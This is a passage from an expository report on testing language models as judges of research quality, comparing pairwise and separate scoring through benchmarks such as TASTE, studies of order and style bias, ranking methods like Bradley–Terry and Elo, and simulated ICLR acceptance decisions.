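The fine-tuned model's results are consistent with 8% of the reference answers being wrong at every distance. Its 78.7% on adjacent pairs would then correspond to a real accuracy of 84%, and the formulas would predict scores of 90% at distance 2 and 92% at distance 3, close to the observed 89% and 92%. But GPT-5.2 High agreed with the reference on 47 of the same 50 distant pairs, so at most three of those reference answers can be wrong unless GPT-5.2 High sometimes made the same mistake as the journals. Some of the fine-tuned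 model's apparent errors on distant pairs are therefore probably real mistakes rather than errors in the reference.

Gong and colleagues argue that noise in the labels affects every evaluator equally, so comparisons between evaluators stay valid. This holds if the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated to the journals' mistakes, although noise shrinks the measured differences. If 8% of the labels are wrong, a real difference of ten percentage points is measured as 8.4. The argument is weaker for a model trained on journal tiers, because it may learn which topics the leading journals prefer and then match their decisions even when the idea is weak.

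### TASTE and its two-point gap

Keeping only pairs with a wide gap is one way to get cleaner reference answers. Baig and colleagues did this in August 2026 for TASTE, their benchmark of AI safety proposals.

The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. For each question, the model wrote 80 new proposals. A largely automated selection, which favoured proposals similar to the human ones, kept three for each of 45 questions, 135 in all. The model then rewrote them in a format of 200 to 250 words.

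Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them scored each set of three proposals and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each revised their own scores.

A pair of proposals qualified for the TASTE benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The proposal with the higher score became the reference answer. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answered different questions, so the researcher had never seen them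 side by side. The reference answers are therefore preferences implied by the scores, and most of them assume that the researcher used the scale the same way across questions.

Baig and colleagues checked the answers by comparing each strongly confident preference with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

| Preferences checked | Gap of at least one point | Gap of at least two points |
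|---|---|---|
| After discussion, same question | 68% | 83% |
| After discussion, different questions | 64% | 79% |
| Before discussion, same question | 59% | 46% |
| Before discussion, different questions | 54% | 59% |

After discussion, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement by 15 percentage points in both groups. By subtraction, agreement on pairs exactly one point apart was about 61% in each group. The 83% figure is based on only 18 comparisons, compared with 135 for the 79% figure.

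Before the discussion, the same requirement had little or no effect, because a wide gap between unreliable scores doesn't show that the proposals differ much. Some of the gaps came from mistakes. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions, and 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it is less likely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% in which the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

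Agreement on pairs from the same question fell after discussion from 56% to 46% among researchers with weak confidence, and from 49% to 42% among those with medium confidence. These drops may be due to chance, but they show that the cleaner answers came from combining discussion with strict selection.

The selection also made the test easier. After discussion, strongly confident researchers preferred one proposal to the other in 979 pairs, but only 166 of these had a gap of two points. TASTE therefore leaves out about five-sixths of the 979, along with all the ties. A laboratory choosing among the best proposals on a shortlist would mostly face the kind of pair that TASTE excludes.

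Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the final benchmark at 77%. For each proposal, they randomly drew a score from one of the two researchers who had scored it in the other discussion pair, then checked whether the proposal with the higher score was the reference answer. The estimate covers 85 of the 92 pairs because the scores tied in the other seven. Different people may have scored the two proposals being compared, so some of the errors come from differences between lenient and strict scorers. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement.

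The estimate of human agreement also depends on which pairs the cap removed, and it ranged from 70% to 82% across random choices of pairs to drop. Without the four most frequent proposals, it was about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 reference answers, so the benchmark reflects that person's taste more than anyone else's.

### How the models did on TASTE

Baig and colleagues asked nineteen models to predict which of two proposals the researcher had scored higher. They showed each model every pair in both orders and averaged its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59%. Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, scored 51%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. The nineteen models averaged 52%.

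Most of these scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. Over 92 independent pairs, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, and the best of nineteen random guessers would score about 60% on average. Other results suggest Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues allowed it more reasoning, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs that exclude the four most frequent proposals.

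The human figure of 77% comes from researchers who had each discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas the models worked alone. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

Errors in the reference answers do not explain the models' low scores. On the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the reference answer, Fable 5 was still right only 64% of the time and Kimi K3 57%. Correcting for errors also raises the scores only slightly. If 13% of the reference answers are wrong, which is consistent with the 77% human agreement, a model that scores 60% is actually right about 64% of the time.

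The models did poorly on the wide-gap pairs too, although GPT-5.2 High had scored 85% on management pitches two tiers apart. A two-point gap in TASTE isn't equivalent to a gap of two journal tiers. A single model wrote all of the TASTE proposals, and the selection had already removed many of the weaker ones, so even the pairs with the widest gaps may differ less in quality than a paper in a leading journal and one two tiers below.

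Accuracy can also depend on whether the two proposals answer the same question. With the questions visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question. Human agreement was slightly higher on pairs from the same question, at 82% against 76%. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Their written explanations relied mainly on the question in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same one, and in 5% of cases otherwise. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though Fable 5 still reached only 47%.

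Baig and colleagues also asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' answers on importance correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their answers on novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but had a correlation close to zero or slightly negative with their own choices. The models could therefore detect something associated with the researchers' preferences, but it had little influence on which proposal they chose.

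Different instructions or examples might recover some of that information. Kimi K3 reached 66% when the prompt included the researchers' earlier judgements, but the same examples lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations also often relied on crude cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

Comparing proposals in pairs doesn't give an evaluator judgement it lacks. If experts score two proposals 2 and 4 but a model typically judges them equally good, the distance in Thurstone's formula is zero and the model's accuracy is 50%, no matter how far apart the experts' scores are.

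### A procedure for choosing pairs

Suppose a laboratory has 120 past proposals, 30 in each of four tiers, and can afford 300 comparisons to test an evaluator.

1. Check the tiers. If they come from one person's scores, the laboratory should have someone else score the proposals independently, at least those that will form the distant pairs. Otherwise some of the widest gaps will be misreadings.

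2. Draw the pairs separately for each distance. A random draw would give about 150, 100 and 50 pairs. With 100 at each distance, the margin of error for an accuracy of 90% at distance 3 falls from about eight percentage points to six. The adjacent pairs should be spread evenly over the three boundaries, since one boundary may be much harder than the others.

3. Limit how often a proposal appears. The 300 pairs have 600 places, an average of five per proposal. The top and bottom tiers fill more of them because they supply all the pairs at distance 3, so their proposals appear about six times each. A limit of seven is therefore practical, and it prevents one unusual proposal from deciding the result.

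4. Match topic and length. If the better proposals in the test are also longer, an evaluator can score well by choosing the longer text. Both studies of research ideas reduced this problem by rewriting every item to a similar length, 120 to 150 words for the management pitches and 200 to 250 for TASTE. Pairing proposals on the same topic likewise stops an evaluator from winning with a preference for fashionable subjects. But a laboratory that has to choose between topics also needs pairs from different ones, and it should report the two groups separately, because the evaluator may do well on one and badly on the other.

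5. Fix the list before any evaluator sees it. Gong and colleagues drew their pairs with a fixed random seed and gave all their models the same 300. Baig and colleagues applied their cap with a rule that ignored whether the other researchers agreed with the reference answers. Either precaution makes it harder to choose pairs that favour one result.

6. Report the accuracy and the number of pairs at each distance, with human agreement on the same pairs where it is available. For an overall figure, the laboratory should weight the accuracies by the mix it expects in use and state the weights. If 80% of its real choices will be between neighbouring tiers, 15% between tiers two apart and 5% between tiers three apart, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would be an 80.9% evaluator for that purpose, even though it scored 84.3% in its published test.

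## How to ask for a comparison, and what can distort the answer

An evaluator may favour one of two items for reasons other than quality, such as being read second, being longer or sounding more confident. A careful procedure removes some of these effects and makes others visible.

### From two texts to one result

The first step is to delete anything that reveals where an item came from, such as authors, institutions and venue. If journal rank is the reference answer, an evaluator that recognises the journal can score well without judging the research. For AI-written proposals, the name of the model that wrote each one should also be removed, since language models may favour their own text. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lit2Test, a benchmark on which four models write research proposals. A fifth model evaluated the proposals without being told which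 model wrote each one.

The prompt should also state a criterion that matches the reference answer. The prompt in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) asks which of two papers has more citations and includes their publication dates, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. In TASTE, the reference answer is a researcher's score, and Baig and colleagues tested the models with and without the instructions the researchers had followed. The instructions helped 15 of the 19 models and raised average accuracy from 47% to 52%, which is still close to guessing.

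The evaluator sees each pair twice, with the order of the items swapped the second time. It can answer with a choice or with a probability that the first item is better. In TASTE, the evaluator writes a paragraph of reasons and then gives a probability, which distinguishes a slight preference (0.55) from a strong one (0.95).

Finally, the experimenter combines the two answers into one result per pair. Counting them as separate observations would make the test look twice as large as it is.

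### Split verdicts

A verdict is split when the evaluator prefers one item in the first order and the other in the second. In this invented example, each number is the probability the evaluator assigns to the better item.

| Pair | Better item first | Better item second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
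| 5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The evaluator is right in both orders on pairs 1 to 5 and wrong in both on pairs 9 and 10. On pairs 6 to 8 its verdict changes with the order, so its accuracy depends on how the experimenter counts those three pairs.

| Rule for split verdicts | Accuracy | Random guessing | Always choosing the first item |
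|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Averaged probabilities | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Counted as wrong | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Left out | 71% (5 of 7) | 50% | No result |

With averaged probabilities, pairs 6 and 7 count as right and pair 8 as wrong. Baig and colleagues use this rule and give half credit when the average is exactly 0.5. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* counts split verdicts as wrong. Under that rule, random guessing would score 25%, so an accuracy of 50% is better than chance.

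Averaging uses the most information, but it requires probabilities that reflect how confident the evaluator is. If an evaluator gives 0.9 whenever it has any preference, averaging adds little information beyond its choices. In that case, half credit is the simplest rule that doesn't penalise an evaluator below the score it would get by guessing.

With several evaluators, the experimenter can also require a minimum level of agreement. Braun and Forell (2025), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, ask several models about every pair in both orders and record a draw if too few answers agree. If eight of ten answers favour the same item, it wins under a 75% threshold but draws under a 90% one. Stricter thresholds produce more draws and so discard more information. Their alternative counts every answer separately, so the favoured item would lead by eight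 votes to two.

The prompt can also let the evaluator declare a tie. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers compared AI-written proposals and could also answer "Both Bad". Comparisons alone don't show whether the winner is any good, and that option partly fixes this.

### How much the order matters

The order effect varies greatly between models and tasks. In *FiRE* (2026), language models compared translations from English into Chinese, and more than 30% of their judgements on single criteria changed when the translations appeared in the opposite order. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a model decided whether two research hypotheses were essentially the same, and reversing their order changed only 5 of 180 decisions.

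The direction of the order effect varies too. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a single model changed its choice on about 9% of pairs when the order was swapped, in each of two political science studies. It leaned towards the second item in one study and almost equally towards both in the other. Measuring a model's order effect on one task therefore doesn't provide a correction for another.

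In TASTE, Baig and colleagues measured how much each model's preference probability changed when they swapped the order of the two proposals. The average change was 25 percentage points for the most sensitive model. But a model's answer can also change when it is given the same prompt again, so they repeated the questions with the proposals in the same order.

| Model | Average change after swapping | Average change after repeating | Accuracy |
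|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4 points | 4 points | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 8 points | 8 points | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 points | 9 points | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 points | 19 points | 41% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 points | 16 points | 52% |

Much of the apparent order effect was therefore ordinary variation between runs. For Fable 5 and Kimi K3, swapping the proposals changed the answer no more than asking again in the same order did.

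Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.46 across the nineteen models), even though accuracy was calculated from probabilities averaged over both orders. The correlation depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the least accurate model and among the most sensitive. Without it, the correlation recalculated from the rounded figures is about −0.28, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

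### What averaging cannot recover

Suppose the better item leads by 0.5 on the quality scale and the evaluator's impression of the difference varies with a standard deviation of 1. With no order effect, the evaluator would choose correctly 69% of the time. If it also gave a bonus of 2 to whichever item came first, it would be right 99% of the time when the better item came first and 7% of the time when it came second, or 53% on average.

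Averaging has removed the bias, in that the better item no longer gains or loses from its position. But accuracy is only 3 points above guessing instead of 19. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the verdict is split on 93% of the pairs, and a split verdict doesn't show which item the evaluator would have preferred without the bonus.

Asking for probabilities can preserve some of the information that choices lose. If the evaluator reported how much better one item seemed than the other, the bonus would raise one report by 2 and lower the other by 2, so averaging them would cancel it. Averaging two independent readings also reduces the noise, so the evaluator would be right 76% of the time. This works only if the bonus is the same in both orders and the reports are fine enough to show the difference between the items as well as the bonus. For example, probabilities of 0.99 in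 one order and 0.01 in the other average to 0.5 whichever item is better.

Even with probabilities, a model may be sensitive to order because it cannot reliably tell which of the two proposals is better. In that case, averaging cannot correct the poor judgement that causes the order effect. This could explain the correlation in TASTE.

Leaving out split verdicts creates a different problem, because reporting only the accuracy on the remaining pairs can make a nearly useless evaluator look excellent. In the example, the evaluator gives a consistent answer on only 7% of pairs, but 92% of those answers are right.

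Wang, Yuan and colleagues avoid this by reporting split verdicts separately. Of their 1,200 pairs, 250 were sensitive to order, meaning that swapping the order changed the winner or that at least one of the two verdicts was a tie. They ranked the four models from the other 950 pairs, then checked whether the excluded pairs could change the ranking. Counting all 250 as ties left it unchanged. The worst-case assignment could swap neighbouring models, but the top two stayed ahead of the bottom two.

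Showing every pair in both orders doubles the cost. A cheaper option for a large ranking is to show each pair once, in a random order, and estimate the order effect from all the comparisons together. *DIAL* (2026) draws on statistical work from the 1970s that adds such a term to the Bradley–Terry model. If b is the advantage of coming first, an item with strength s beats a second item with strength t with probability

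1 / (1 + e^(t − s − b))

The estimate requires items to appear in both positions. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026), the order of the papers in a pair depended on their ID numbers, so an untrained model's preference for one position made it rank papers with low numbers systematically too high or too low.

### Irrelevant differences side by side

Swapping the order of the items does not correct an evaluator's preference for confident or elaborate writing, because the style moves with the item. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* whether comparisons are more vulnerable to such preferences than separate scores.

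One experiment used four open models from Meta and Alibaba to judge pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. After an evaluator chose the answer it preferred, an OpenAI model rewrote the losing answer in a different style, instructed to leave its facts alone. The evaluator then judged the pair again, either by comparing the answers in both orders or by scoring each one from 1 to 7.

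| Change to the losing answer | Preferences reversed in comparisons | Preferences reversed in separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones overall. The experiment had no neutral rewrite as a control, so any change of wording might have caused some of the reversals.

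A low reversal rate could also mean that the scores barely change in response to anything. Tripathi and colleagues' second experiment makes this less likely. They wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that software could check. When both answers followed all three, the evaluator gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. In comparisons, it declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although ties were allowed. They then made some answers break one, two or three of the instructions and sound more assertive. The comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the altered answer broke only one or two instructions, but the correct answer still got the higher score about as often as before.

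If confidence isn't part of the criterion, two equally good answers could both get a 6 when scored separately, even if one sounds more confident. When an evaluator compares them side by side, that difference in tone may be all it has to base its choice on.

In Thurstone's model, comparing items side by side can increase the effect of style even if the evaluator gives style no more weight than when judging them separately. Suppose two items are equally good, but one has a stylistic advantage worth 0.3, and the noise in each impression has a standard deviation of 1. Separate judgements favour the more stylish item 58% of the time. If side-by-side reading gives the two errors a correlation of 0.8, the share rises to 68%. This is because shared errors cancel, so any remaining difference, relevant or not, has more influence on the result.

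Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) also found, in *The Comparative Trap*, that comparisons strengthen a preference for long and authoritative answers. They had the evaluator reason about each answer separately before comparing them. This method improved its comparisons on a test with deliberately misleading answers and did better than separate scoring on MT-Bench.

Order also affects separate scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the material in a scoring rubric changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset.

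### From chatbot answers to research

The 35% figure may not hold for research proposals. Tripathi and colleagues used much weaker models than those available now, and their second experiment had a clear standard of correctness. Benchmarks such as TASTE also rewrite their proposals in a common format, which removes some stylistic differences.

Lit2Test provides more direct evidence. Wang, Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare proposals with copies that had harmless changes in wording, and all 120 comparisons were ties. When they planted an obvious defect in one part of a proposal, such as a measurement that could not settle the question, the model chose the intact version every time. It also chose the intact versions on balance when the defects were subtle. A current model with a detailed rubric can therefore ignore some changes in wording and still detect changes in substance. But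 these edits did not try to make a proposal more persuasive, so the result doesn't rule out a bias toward assertive writing.

The problem could be worse for research, because "stronger proposal" is a vaguer criterion than "follows these three instructions" and leaves more room for style to affect the answer. It can also be hard to decide what is irrelevant, since a longer proposal may contain padding or the experimental details that make it convincing. In *Ideation Arena*, the AI evaluators' preference for length was not much stronger than the researchers'. The researchers preferred the longer of two proposals in 53% to 59% of comparisons between systems of similar strength, depending on the criterion, and the AI evaluators did so in 51% to 62% of their decisive answers.

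### The question behind the proposal

TASTE describes a distraction that comes from the prompt rather than the proposals. The models tended to judge proposals by how well they answered the research question. This tendency mattered most when both proposals answered the same question, perhaps because the fit is then easy to compare.

Hiding the question raised the five leading models' average accuracy on the 18 pairs of this kind by 17 points, from about 29% to about 47%. Of all nineteen models, sixteen improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. On the 74 pairs from different questions, hiding the question made no difference on average to the five leading models' accuracy.

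An accuracy of 29% suggests that the proposal that better fit the question was often not the one the researcher preferred. Removing the question removed this misleading cue but did not improve the models' judgement, since 47% is no better than guessing. The improvement also amounts to only about three of the 18 pairs.

The models had explicit instructions not to focus on the question, just as Tripathi and colleagues' evaluators had instructions to ignore length. When the task allows, removing a distraction is safer than telling the evaluator to ignore it.

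### Checks for each fault

A swap test reveals order effects. The experimenter should report how often the preferred item changes and which position the evaluator favors. *mimeo* (2026) points out that random guessing no longer implies 50% consistency if the evaluator can declare ties. An evaluator that randomly answers "first" 40% of the time, "second" 40% and "tie" 20% would be consistent on 36% of pairs. One that randomly declares a tie 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly would be consistent on 66%.

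Repeated runs show how much of that inconsistency is due to order. In *JEV versus LLMs*, identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time, so random variation explains little of the 9% that changed after a swap. *Language Model Council* (2024) ran each of two nearly identical prompts five times in each order. Comparing each of the ten answers in one order with each of the ten in the other gives 100 combinations per pair and also shows whether a trivial change of wording affects the result.

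If an evaluator is much less accurate on length-matched pairs than on other pairs at the same distance, length was probably helping it. The experimenter can also compare its accuracy on pairs where the better item is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the better item is shorter. A result of 80% on the first group and 55% on the second would be a clear warning that the evaluator favors longer items. For full papers, *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* keeps only the first ten pages, which reduces differences in length but may cut off evidence that matters.

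An experimenter can test whether style sways an evaluator by planting changes in a proposal. One copy is reworded to sound more assertive, another is reworded neutrally, and the evaluator compares each with the original. If the assertive copy wins much more often than the neutral one, the evaluator is responding to tone. The test also needs a third copy with a real flaw, such as a missing control group, because an evaluator that calls every pair a tie would pass the comparisons with the first two copies.

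## Comparing the formats fairly when the aim is a ranking or a decision

Someone evaluating many papers usually wants a ranking of all of them or a decision on each one. Scoring papers separately gives a ranking immediately, but pairwise comparisons have to be combined first, and the method of combining them affects the result. Two studies of the same language model, both on submissions to ICLR, reached opposite conclusions about which format works better. Differences in how they tested the formats could explain much of the disagreement.

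### From comparisons to a ranking

Suppose an evaluator makes nine comparisons among four papers. It compares A with B, B with C, and C with D, three times each. In each pair, the first paper wins twice and loses once.

Counting wins leaves B and C level, with three wins out of six each. But B's losses to A were against a stronger opponent, and C's wins over D were against a weaker one. Bradley–Terry fitting takes this into account. It looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable, which means maximising the sum, over all comparisons, of

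ln P(winner beats loser)

At the best fit, each paper's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Here A must beat B with probability 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1, so their strengths differ by ln 2, or 0.69. The same holds for B over C and for C over D. The fit also predicts unobserved results, such as A against D. A should win with odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

The fit fails unless a chain of comparisons links all the papers. It also fails if one paper wins every time, because a higher estimated strength for that paper always matches the results better. Software usually prevents this with a small penalty on extreme strengths.

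Elo ratings start every paper at the same number, such as 1500, and change after each comparison. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Paper A's new rating is its old rating plus 32 times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected one. If two papers are both rated 1500, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. If the winner beats the same opponent again, it gains 14.5, because the new ratings made a second win more likely.

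| Paper | Wins | Bradley–Terry strength | Elo, first sequence | Elo, second sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 1.04 | 1512 | 1519 |
| B | 3 of 6 | 0.35 | 1501 | 1493 |
| C | 3 of 6 | −0.35 | 1500 | 1507 |
| D | 1 of 3 | −1.04 | 1487 | 1481 |

Both Elo columns use the same nine results. In the first sequence, the evaluator compares A with B, then B with C, then C with D, with the upset last in each pair. In the second, it compares B with C, then C with D, then A with B, with the upset first in the last two pairs. Elo gives more weight to recent results, so the second sequence puts C above B. The Bradley–Terry strengths are the same in any sequence. Elo also needs many comparisons to spread the papers out. On the Elo scale, the Bradley–Terry strengths of A and D are 361 points apart, but after nine comparisons their Elo ratings differ by only 25 or 38 points, depending on the sequence.

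A Swiss tournament, another method from chess, pairs papers at random in the first round and then pairs those with similar records. Four papers need two rounds. If A beats D and B beats C in the first round, the second pairs A with B and C with D. If A and C then win, A finishes with two wins, B and C with one each, and D with none. This takes only four comparisons, but it leaves B and C tied even though B beat C. If a draw counts as half a win, a tournament of R rounds can produce at most 2R + 1 different totals, regardless of the number of papers.

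### The price in model calls

Scoring each paper once takes one call per paper. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of papers, so large rankings rely on a sample of pairs.

| Method | Calls for n papers | 232 papers | 11,513 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per paper | n | 232 | 11,513 |
| Ten random comparisons per paper | 5n | 1,160 | 57,565 |
| Swiss tournament | about (n/2) × log₂ n | 928 | 80,584 |
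| Every pair once | n(n − 1)/2 | 26,796 | 66,268,828 |

Each comparison also puts two papers in the prompt, so it costs more than a call that scores one.

The first few comparisons of each paper improve the ranking most. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, GPT-5-mini compared 1,000 ICLR 2025 submissions in random pairs, with every paper appearing once per round. After five rounds, a randomly chosen accepted paper ranked above a randomly chosen rejected one 65.2% of the time. This rose to 68.6% after ten rounds, 70.1% after twenty and 70.8% after forty. The last twenty rounds added 0.7 percentage points and cost about $60 of the roughly $120 total.

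### From a ranking to a decision

Because Bradley–Terry strengths have no fixed zero, a decision needs a threshold from somewhere else.

One option is to accept a fixed share of the papers. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* accepts the top 31.4%, the average acceptance rate at ICLR in 2023 and 2024. This is reasonable if the new submissions are about as good as the old ones.

Another is to stretch the ranking over a familiar scale, with the lowest paper at 1 and the highest at 10. In the example, the Bradley–Terry strengths give the four papers scores of 10, 7, 4 and 1. With an acceptance threshold of 6, A and B are accepted and C and D are rejected, whether all four papers are terrible or all four are excellent.

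A safer way is to add papers with known outcomes to the pool. If several papers that were barely accepted last year rank between B and C, then A and B meet last year's standard. One such paper would not be enough, since its acceptance may have been a mistake. Adding these papers requires extra comparisons.

### Comparisons that found more-cited papers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), simulated the selection of papers for ICLR 2024. They gave GPT-4o-mini the titles, abstracts, captions and main text of two submissions and told it to act as an area chair who could accept only one. It wrote two sentences on the strengths and weaknesses of each paper and then chose. They collected 3 million such choices on 7,158 submissions for about $1,350 and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them. They accepted as many papers as the conference had and looked up how often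 those papers were cited.

For the alternative, three copies of the model reviewed each paper, and a fourth call turned their reviews into one rating from 1 to 10.

| Selection method | Average citations of accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | 20.00 |
| Comparisons, with the conference's mix of research areas | 18.97 |
| Human decisions | 19.36 |
| Separate ratings | 11.41 |
| Random choice | 8.56 |

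Papers chosen by comparison averaged about 11.4 more citations than papers chosen at random, and papers chosen by rating averaged about 2.9 more. Most of the ratings were 6 or 7, so they separated few papers.

Zhang and colleagues point out that citations favour the human decisions, because acceptance makes a paper more visible. The comparisons therefore did well to match those decisions on citations. The model's selection was rather different from the conference's. It included only 41% of the accepted papers, when a random selection of the same size would have included 31%.

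The model's selection was also less varied. To measure the novelty of a paper's topic, Zhang and colleagues represented each abstract's content as a list of numbers and measured its distance to the most similar abstract at the same conference. The model's top papers were closer to their nearest neighbours than the humans' top papers were, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the five conferences studied. More of the model's top papers also came from a few institutions. Ten institutions supplied 37.2% of its top-tier papers for ICLR 2024, against 26.7% of the human selection. For ICLR 2023, the shares were 43.8% and 27.0%. The model accepted 56% of robotics papers, compared with 32% for humans, but only 12% of learning theory papers, compared with half for humans.

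These checks compare the model with people. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat them for the papers with the highest separate ratings, so GPT-4o-mini might show the same preferences when it scores papers one at a time.

The test was also uneven, because the ratings used four calls per paper and the comparisons about 420. With only 1,000 comparisons in total, the selection was hardly better than random. Comparisons also had the advantage with two other models, where the selected papers averaged 18.3 citations with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16.8 with Claude 3 Haiku. But the baseline for both was GPT-4o-mini's 11.4 with separate ratings, so these figures don't show how well Gemini or Claude would have done with ratings of their own.

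### Separate scores with a corrected threshold

In October 2026, Huang and Zhou published a test of the same model with a different outcome. The reference answer was the reviewers' mean score. GPT-4o-mini scored each of the 232 ICLR 2025 abstracts once from 1 to 10 and made 1,160 pairwise comparisons. Huang and Zhou converted the comparisons into Elo ratings and rescaled them to the same range. They then counted every paper at 6 or above as accepted.

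| | Separate scores | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with reviewers | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Below-threshold papers rejected | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy of decisions | 42.2% | 64.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.034 | 0.267 |

The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, and the small gap in correlation could easily be due to chance, but they led to very different decisions. Of the 140 papers that reviewers had scored below 6, using the separate scores led to six rejections, and using the Elo ratings led to 93. GPT-4o-mini gave a 7 to one submission, on mapping the history of a research field, and praised its "novel approach", although three reviewers had each given it the lowest possible score of 1.

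Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of decisions agree beyond what chance would produce:

(agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is useful here because a program that rejects every paper would score 0, even though its accuracy on this set would be 60.3%.

Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, averaging three scores per paper and using 25 comparisons per paper for Elo. They calculated decisions on the 8,655 papers that authors had not withdrawn. This time they also tried a second threshold for each method, set to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did (59.5%).

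| Threshold | Method | Below-threshold papers rejected | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Separate scores | 0.5% | 40.8% | 0.004 |
| 6 | Elo | 61.4% | 55.3% | 0.076 |
| Matched to the true rate | Separate scores | 66.9% | 57.7% | 0.112 |
| Matched to the true rate | Elo | 62.7% | 55.6% | 0.079 |

Moving the threshold to about 7.67 put the separate scores ahead. The correction made little difference to Elo, because the stretched scale already put about 58% of the papers below the threshold for acceptance. Elo's large advantage at a threshold of 6 therefore came from where its ratings fell on the scale, and much of that resulted from the stretching.

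After recalibration, the separate scores had a small but probably real lead, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa from 0.006 to 0.058. Neither method was good enough to use by itself. Rejecting every paper would still have been more accurate, and a single human reviewer reached a kappa of 0.341 when compared with the mean of the other reviewers.

Elo's kappa fell from 0.267 on the small set to 0.076 on the large one. In the large set, 61% of the papers had mean scores from 5 up to 7, close to the threshold, where decisions are hardest. A conference that relies on a kappa from a hand-picked set could therefore greatly overestimate how well the method will perform.

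The Swiss tournament did worst on the small set, where its correlation with the reviewers was only 0.08. On the large set, its scores were too coarse to separate many papers. Fourteen rounds produced just 23 different totals for 11,513 papers, and 2,404 papers had the same total. About 15% of all pairs were tied, and the matched threshold fell within a group of 1,819 tied papers.

### The same number of calls

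The 1,160 comparisons on the small set used five calls per paper, while scoring each paper separately had used only one. Huang and Zhou therefore had the model score each paper five times and averaged the results.

| Method | Calls per paper | Rank correlation | Kappa at 6 | Kappa at matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 1 | 0.396 | 0.046 | 0.288 |
| Separate scores | 2 | 0.460 | 0.046 | 0.349 |
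| Separate scores | 3 | 0.460 | 0.046 | 0.322 |
| Separate scores | 4 | 0.446 | 0.052 | 0.251 |
| Separate scores | 5 | 0.482 | 0.046 | 0.296 |
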